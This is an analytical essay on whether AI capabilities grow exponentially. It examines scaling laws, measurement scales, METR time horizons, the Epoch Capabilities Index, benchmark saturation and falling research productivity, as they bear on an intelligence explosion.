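Thorstad concludes that exponential increases in computing power lead at best to linear improvements on tasks related to intelligence. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power of chess programs rose roughly a hundred-million-fold. Their Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another, rose by about 38 points a year, taking them from novice level to far above any human. The average error in the US weather agency's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. In both fields, each tenfold increase in computing power came with about the same gain in performance.

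The reason is easy to see in some of these fields. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and each extra turn multiplies that number by ten. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only linear growth in how many turns ahead a program can look. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

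The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract the computing power from only five. Their oil result uses data from BP alone, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or erratic. It also depends on correcting for the growing difficulty of finding oil, which lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points a year at a given level of computing.

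Algorithms also improved while computing power grew. A new search method made Go programs much stronger in 2006. Thompson and colleagues also cite a calculation that a modern chess program running on a single PC from 1994 could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue did so several years later with far more computing power.

The data don't clearly favor the logarithmic rule, either. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent, and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The power law explained less of the variation than the logarithmic rule for chess (80% instead of 88%) but more for Go (63% instead of 49%). These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the logarithmic rule was fitted to ratings and the power law to their logarithms. Under the power law, chess ratings grow exponentially,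 by about 1.6% a year. With exponents this small, it is hard to tell slow exponential growth from a straight line.

In some fields, straight-line improvement has to end anyway. If each tenfold increase in computing reduces a 3°F error by a third of a degree, the error will reach zero after nine increases. Protein prediction scores can't rise above 100, which is a perfect prediction, however much computing is used.

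### Scaling laws

These are older results. The records stop in 2021, and they include none of the language models that have driven most progress in AI since. Researchers describe the effect of computing on such models with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. The simplest version is

L = A/C^α

where C is the computing power that goes into training, A is a constant, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much computing. If α is 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times.

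Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) illustrates this with a well-known early graph in which the loss, or error, falls from 6 to 3 as computing rises a millionfold. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that developers really had increased computing that much, but that halving the error again would take another millionfold increase. He called the relationship reliable over many orders of magnitude but "pretty bad".

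More recent estimates of the exponents are not much larger. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.05 to 0.10. Even at 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, which the three physicists consider unsustainable because of the energy required.

Their critics reply that the simple formula leaves something out. Nobody can predict every word of a text, so the loss has a floor above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes this floor in its definition of a scaling law:

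L = L∞ + A/C^α

Leaving out the floor can make a large exponent look small. Suppose the floor is 0.1, the loss starts at 1, and α is really 1/3. A thousandfold increase in computing power lowers the loss to 0.19, and a second thousandfold increase lowers it only to 0.109. Fitting the formula without a floor to the second increase would give an exponent of about 0.08, even though the part of the loss above the floor fell tenfold both times.

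Succi and colleagues answer that, whatever the reason, the total loss still falls very slowly at the sizes that matter. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the models are learning slowly. If the floor comes from words that nobody could predict, only the loss above it reflects how much a model still has to learn, and that part could be shrinking much faster than the total.

Succi and colleagues do accept Sharma and Kaplan's theoretical explanation for small exponents, in which a model covers a smooth surface with flat patches. On a surface with d dimensions, halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many patches and cuts the squared error by a factor of 16, so the exponent is 4/d. They put d at around 100 for language models. The exponent would then be 0.04, and halving the loss would take about 33 million (2^25) times the resources. Thorstad cites the same growth in transistors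 over 50 years of Moore's law, which would therefore be enough to halve the loss once.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, because the slope can differ from one setting to another. Thorstad points out that a power law with a small exponent falls short of the proportionality Chalmers's argument needs. But if computing power keeps growing exponentially for other reasons, such as rising investment, then under a power law the loss (or the part of it above the floor) still shrinks by a constant percentage each year. If α is 0.05 and computing power doubles every year, that loss would halve every 20 years.

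### Linear in Elo, exponential in odds

Thorstad says that nobody has yet provided a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement, and he invites anyone who thinks these measures miss the point to name one. Ord argues that the chess results can be read as exponential improvement on another natural scale. He objects to papers that contrast chess with other fields by calling its progress "only" linear.

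Scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a real zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. A four-meter plank is twice as long as a two-meter one whether we measure them in meters or feet.

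Doubling, and therefore exponential growth, has a definite meaning only on a ratio scale. On an interval scale we can say that growth is linear, or that each year's gain is twice the last, but we can't say that the level has doubled. On an ordinal scale we can say only that the level has gone up.

Elo is an interval scale. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to every rating, all the predictions would stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between two players. (This also means that the growth of 1.6% a year in chess ratings has no real meaning. The percentage would change with the added points.) A player with a lead of D points has odds of winning of

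odds = 10^(D/400)

if we count a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 gives a hundred to one. A program that gains a steady 40 points a year is improving linearly in Elo. Against an opponent of fixed strength, it multiplies its odds each year by 10^(40/400), or about 1.26, so in odds it is improving exponentially, by 26% a year.

The same conversion changes the result for chess. Ten times the computing power brought 242 points, which multiplies a program's odds by about four. The odds were therefore roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.6, and the yearly gain of 38 points meant that they grew by about 24% a year. Exponential growth in computing power did bring exponential growth in the odds, and that growth was not especially slow.

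But this doesn't make chess programs 24% more intelligent every year. Odds are a ratio scale only for winning games, and they change with the kind of contest. If there were no draws, a player with ten-to-one odds in a single game would have odds of 42 to one in a best-of-three match. Doubling a player's odds doesn't make the player twice as good at chess in any other sense, so Elo and odds are both reasonable choices of scale.

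IQ scores, which only rank people, are even less suited to claims about growth rates. Test makers space the scores along a bell curve, so about one person in 6 scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. If a machine gained 15 points a year, its progress would be linear in IQ, but the rarity of people who score as high would grow faster than exponentially. The scale also ends at about 195, the score this method gives the highest-ranking person among 8 billion.

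A percentage of correct answers has a real zero, but how well it measures ability depends on how hard the questions are. It also flattens as it approaches 100%, however fast the system is improving. A model that starts at 50% and halves its errors every year will score 75%, 87.5% and then about 94%, so its score rises more slowly each year even though its error rate falls exponentially.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows how much this can matter in long tasks. Suppose that a model has to get every step right, has the same chance p of doing so each time, and can't correct its mistakes. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is then

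H = log(0.5)/log(p)

A system that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. For task length to double every year, accuracy has to rise by less each year, so apparent diminishing returns on a short test can be exponential growth in the length of task. This calculation rests on severe assumptions, since real systems do correct some of their mistakes. But METR's time horizon is a similar measure, and Ord notes that it has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Thorstad's remark that nobody has offered an exponential metric is therefore out of date.

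The loss in a scaling law is itself the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. So the same millionfold increase in computing can be described as halving the error or as making the model's predictions 20 times better.

Ord's argument has less force for weather forecasts, because an error in degrees has a real zero and a plain meaning. The error in three-day forecasts shrank by about 1.5% a year between 1972 and 2017. We could call this exponential improvement, but at that rate the error would halve only every 47 years.

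### What survives a change of scale

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, so no experiment on a machine could show which description is right. The logarithm of a double exponential is likewise an ordinary exponential, so even a claim of super-exponential growth can be false on a different scale.

Ord shows that whether a measure reaches infinity by a finite date is a more robust property. He calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one reaches infinity by a finite date, so does the other. For example, the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10) goes to infinity after ten years. Its logarithm rises far more slowly, reaching 4.6 when the original is at 100 and 11.5 when it is at 100,000, but it also passes every finite level before the ten years are over. An exponential and its logarithm are also similar, but neither reaches infinity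 at any date. Taking the logarithm of a measure therefore doesn't change whether its growth has a mathematical singularity.

This is of limited use because real growth will probably stop following the equations at some finite level. Before that point, the steepness of the curve can still depend on the scale used to measure growth.

Simpler claims stay true on any scale that ranks intelligence in the same order. A machine that meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine meets it on all of these scales, and from the same date. Chalmers's AI++ requires more, because its comparison to the gap between a human and a mouse makes sense only if we can compare the sizes of differences in intelligence.

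Some measures aren't similar at all. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on some date, this time goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%. He compares this to the infinity in the first mathematical description of a black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and not from the black hole itself. Someone could likewise report a singularity in a machine's reliability when the machine had only stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task.

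### What would it mean for intelligence to explode?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether anyone would perceive an explosion in computing power as an explosion in intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants will notice no change, except that the outside universe seems to slow down. Human observers will find the simulation too fast to follow and eventually hard to distinguish from noise. If the extra computing power goes into adding more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society might.

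A mind has more time to think about each decision only if it speeds up relative to its surroundings. Hutter expects the extra time to improve its decisions, but perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from the same information. Many AI programs do better with more computing power. Some can reach the best possible answer on simple search problems, but on realistic learning problems they usually level off before that.

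Ord similarly suggests that current AI might remain worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work, even with unlimited computing power or efficiency. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where there is no clear way to rate an answer, performance might stop improving.

Intelligence may also have an upper limit. In tic-tac-toe, a player that never makes a mistake can't get any better, however fast it thinks. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer could search through every possible game to find it. Hutter supposes that perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. On this scale, intelligence rises steadily to 1. But if we measure it by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs' scores go to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter doubts that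 this would be a real explosion, because on the original scale each step is only a tiny improvement on the last.

Hutter applies the same reasoning to intelligence in general. He and Shane Legg had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power, gets the maximum score. Exponential growth can't last on a bounded scale, since a system that scored 0.001 and doubled its score every year would reach the maximum in about ten years.

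Gains in intelligence can still matter near a ceiling. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. He thinks people are probably far below the ceiling but can't rule out that they are close to it, in which case machines would be more intelligent than people, but people could still understand them.

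Thorstad is right that Moore's law is not evidence that intelligence has doubled every two years. Anyone who claims that intelligence grows exponentially has to offer a scale with a real zero and explain why growth on that scale matters. But his claim that performance has grown "at best" linearly has the same weakness, because it relies on measures that could reasonably be defined differently. And if performance followed a power law in computing power, it could still grow exponentially, at a lower rate.

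Apart from Kurzweil, the main defenders of an intelligence explosion did not need intelligence to be proportional to computing power. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends strong growth with evidence from machine learning, but also argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis is easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The most useful quantity for the feedback loop is how fast machines can find further improvements. Speed has a real zero, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning, but transistor counts and chess ratings don't measure how much a better machine would speed up the research.

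## Have measured AI capabilities grown exponentially?

AI capabilities have grown exponentially on the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. It has doubled every four to seven months for several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, has risen by a fairly constant number of points a year since 2024. These results are compatible because a steady gain on one scale can be a steady doubling on the other. Neither scale measures general intelligence. Both trends also come from years in which AI companies were spending more and more, so they don't show that AI has been improving itself.

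### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. It expresses a model's ability in a unit that people already understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and a program checks their answers. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and averages the successful times (with a geometric mean) to get the task's length.
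2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, and the same program checks its answers. The time the model takes does not count.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, write the curve as

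log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂t

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The number α depends on the model's ability, and β is how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is

H = 2^(α/β)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was first estimated to have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a curve through these two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model would succeed at about 40% of tasks that take a person ten hours and 31% of those that take nineteen hours.

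When an AI tries the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets, every attempt had the same result, while a statistical model that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%. An AI with a five-hour horizon at a 50% success rate is therefore closer to being able to do about half of the five-hour tasks, and unable to do the others however often it tries, than to having an even chance on every attempt.

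Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, objects to the 50% bar. His objection is fair if someone takes the horizon to be the length of job a company could hand over to AI, because most employers would want more than an even chance of success. The choice of bar matters less for the shape of growth. If β stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double in the same time. But β can change, and The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so most of its improvement was on longer tasks.

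### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revised set of tasks that increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The table below combines values from that revision with METR's later estimates for two newer models.

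| AI model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (METR's evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values predate METR's March 2026 correction of an error in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

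Estimates of the doubling time vary more than this. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR's January 2026 table gave 196 days for the whole period but 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are around four months. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. These differences greatly affect projections of the trend. The next table shows where a 12-hour horizon would be two years later.

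| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 129 hours (about three working weeks) |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 768 hours (four to five working months) |
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 3,500 hours (almost two working years) |

The newest models have the most influence on the shorter estimates of the doubling time, and their horizons are the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 came out six months earlier with a horizon of 3.6 hours. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months between the two releases. The doubling time was about a year if the true horizon was 5 hours and about six weeks if it was 66 hours, so these two models can't show whether growth is speeding up.

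METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, mainly because METR has too few long tasks. Once a model completes more than half of the longest ones, METR has to estimate the 50% point by extending the curve to task lengths where it has almost no data. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models failed few of them.

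The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. Errors in the lengths weaken the measured relationship between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches an 80% success rate at a shorter length and, for the most capable models, a 50% success rate at a longer one. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction would perhaps raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

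Even a 60% reduction would remove only 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent rate, while the horizon doubled between seven and eight times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The errors METR has identified could therefore change the doubling time considerably, but they are too small to make the overall growth linear.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents new results that METR published in November 2026 as evidence on AI's ability to do AI research. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

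### A straight line on another scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the same branch of statistics as the time horizon. Item-response theory was developed for exams, where the problem is to compare pupils who answered different questions. It gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best predict who answered what correctly. Epoch AI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the questions. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

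score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. A model that has taken only hard benchmarks can share a scale with one that has taken only easy ones, as long as other models have taken some of each.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the main difference from the time horizon is that METR ties ability to human working time, while Epoch ties it to nothing outside the statistics. Epoch can therefore combine many kinds of benchmark, but a point on its index has no everyday meaning. The zero and the size of a point are both conventions.

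On this scale, GPT-4 scores 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later update, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. The index has therefore risen roughly linearly since 2024.

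This line and the exponential rise of the time horizon can describe the same progress. METR's formula for the horizon is H = 2^(α/β), where α is an ability estimated from successes and failures, the same kind of number as an ECI score. The formula converts α into human time. The horizon doubles whenever α rises by β, so if α rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales give a rough conversion rate. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon doubled about six times, or about four points per doubling. At that rate, a gain of 14 or 15 points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every three and a half months, close to the recent estimates. The same rate would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of more than 60 hours, but that is far beyond the task lengths for which METR had data, and the relationship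 may not hold there.

Nguyen and Fithian used 26 models' results to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a method like METR's did.

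They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But their plot of the models' abilities, rescaled but not converted into time, was almost identical to METR's graph of horizons. METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale may therefore be a better record of steady gains in ability than of steady doublings in task length.

A time horizon can double because time has a true zero. But a ten-hour task is not twice as difficult as a five-hour one in any obvious sense, and an AI that can do it is not twice as intelligent as one that can only do the five-hour task. Differences between ECI scores are meaningful, as they are for chess Elo ratings, but ratios are not, so the ECI can't show that capability has doubled.

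### Why percentage scores can't settle the question

A benchmark score capped at 100% must eventually level off, so the shape of its growth curve reflects the test as well as the AI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) records in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best score was 30% in July and 63% in early September. The score rose 60-fold in the first four months and doubled in the next six weeks, so its relative growth slowed sharply, although its growth in percentage points per month roughly tripled.

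On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on these puzzles with software that managed its working memory using a method designed by OpenAI. The score thus depends on both the model and the software around it.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a revised set of problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Scores will now stay flat however fast AI mathematics improves, so an S-shaped benchmark curve is not evidence of an S-curve in ability. The ECI avoids this problem by moving on to harder benchmarks as models saturate easier ones, and METR likewise has to move on to longer tasks.

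### Exponential, super-exponential or S-shaped?

METR's time horizon estimates for models released since 2019 fit several curves. They could follow a single exponential with a seven-month doubling time and some noise, or two exponentials, with the faster one starting in 2024. Shrinking doubling times could also be a sign of super-exponential growth. METR's method does not favor any of these curves, because it estimates each model's horizon without using its release date.

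An S-curve is hard to exclude as well. If the horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months, it will be 96 hours after a year. If it instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it will be about 89 hours. Nobody could distinguish the two curves with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. After two years the exponential reaches 768 hours and the logistic curve only 437, a difference that would be easier to detect if METR had long enough tasks.

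The speed-up since 2024 may not last. Some of it probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers started with small amounts of reinforcement learning and could increase them many times over within a year or two. Once it takes up a large share of the computing budget, its use can grow only as fast as the budget. Progress would continue, but the trend could return to roughly its earlier pace.

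The latest evidence points towards acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If four points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a lasting increase in points per year means a shorter doubling time.

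That finding depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They make it less likely, but the evidence is still only about a year of faster growth at one company. That is not enough to tell a lasting change of slope from the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper.

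Progress has a different shape again when measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. It is essentially the loss in scaling laws, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies track it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, already had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

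Perplexity alone would suggest that AI capabilities stagnated until late 2025 and then jumped, while the time horizon shows rapid growth throughout. Both can be correct because they measure different parts of what developers do to a model, so no single curve represents the growth of AI capability.

Super-exponential growth in the time horizon would not necessarily be a sign of a feedback loop, either. Take again the model that has to get every step right, and that has an even chance of completing 69 steps when its error rate is 1%. Suppose that engineers reduce the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point every month:

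| Months | Error rate per step | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 10 | 0 | no limit |

This is almost exactly the hyperbola 69/(1 − t/10), which has a mathematical singularity at ten months. No machine improved itself, and the engineers worked at a constant pace. Real error rates are unlikely to fall to zero in a straight line, but the example shows that ordinary progress in reliability can make the horizon grow at an accelerating rate.

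### What the tasks leave out

Ord also says that a time horizon is somewhat like an engineer's mean time between failures. If METR's measure went to infinity, an AI could do tasks like those in the benchmark at any length with perfect reliability. That would be an enormous achievement, but the AI might still learn slowly from experience, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Other AI systems might be much more capable even at the same kind of work, because they could solve harder problems or use less computing power.

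The tasks cover a fairly small part of what people do with their minds. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a 100-fold increase takes more than two years. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

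Time horizons make little sense for some kinds of work, because longer tasks are not reliably harder for AI. METR gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Pay ought to reflect how long a job takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between pay and a model's success rate. Nguyen and Fithian cite similarly weak connections between human time and AI success in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks. AI may be improving quickly in these fields, but time horizons would be a poor measure of that improvement.

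Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, even about software. He says the people who provided the human times were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He also lists several ways the tasks differ from real jobs, which METR's own researchers had acknowledged. A program can score every task, so none needs much judgment about what a good result would be. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

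These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of an engineer's job, but they are weaker objections to the trend. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would be the same. The bias would create a false exponential only if it grew with task length or with the models' ability. Automatic scoring could have this effect, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and developers have concentrated on such problems.

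Consistent with this concern, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no clear acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in areas where correctness is harder to verify.

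METR's update of November 2026 tests this directly. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a new research direction is another kind of work that is hard to train for, because success is difficult to define or slow to appear, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI research includes a lot of such work. But low ability at one date doesn't show how fast ability is rising, and METR will need to repeat these tests on later models to find out.

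Records of real work are another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

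OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough comparison. If each task is assigned the middle of its range of lengths and METR's curve is fitted to both success rates in each month, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% values are very uncertain because they lie well outside the range of the data, but they are consistent with Naam. Success rates on long tasks improved a great deal, while performance on short tasks remained unreliable.

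The level also supports him, since METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a rival company's model in March. However, at the 50% bar, the growth on real tasks is not far from METR's trend. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI's data are therefore good reason to distrust the number of hours on METR's chart, but weaker reason to deny that the number has been growing exponentially.

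### Rising inputs

The computing power, money and number of people devoted to AI all rose over the same years, and this alone could have produced an exponential trend. If the computing power used to train leading models doubles every six months, and the time horizon is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.86, then the horizon will double every seven months even if AI contributes nothing to its own development. If companies increased computing power faster for a few years, the horizon's doubling time would shrink. Similarly, the double exponential in Kurzweil's model came entirely from growth in spending.

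We therefore can't tell from the time horizon which of two situations we are in, because both would have produced the same trend so far. In one, progress depends on inputs that have to keep multiplying, and it will slow down when companies run out of money, chips or electricity. In the other, AI has begun to do the research itself, and progress could continue or accelerate without more hardware.

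METR tried to separate the causes of the recent acceleration through an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal work, rather than from the graph alone. According to the Indian Express, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI as of October 2026.

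## Do improvements compound when each is harder to find than the last?

Improvements can compound if each one adds more to research capacity than to the difficulty of finding the next. Human research has become less productive in nearly every field where economists have measured it, and AI research is unlikely to be an exception. But AI systems doing research would be improving the technology they run on, so their successes would increase the research effort. In the simplest model, the outcome depends on r, the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and most concern how much work AI can do, not how intelligent it is.

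### Falling research productivity

Economists split the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity stayed constant, a team of constant size could produce the same percentage growth every year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does and found it falling sharply across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at the same rate, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, the rise Thorstad cites against Bostrom. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

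The economists calculated these figures by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, not the number actually employed. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell eightfold on their most conservative count of chip research, and 352-fold if they count only Intel and AMD. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that it fell 41-fold from the 1930s. They found a few exceptions. Cotton research became more productive on one measure, and so did some cancer research for about a decade after 1975, before its productivity declined.

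Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so a team's productivity falls unless it multiplies the technology by at least the same factor every year. They remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. By their estimate, if the chip industry had never increased its research effort after 1971, it would still have added more transistors each year than the year before, but each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

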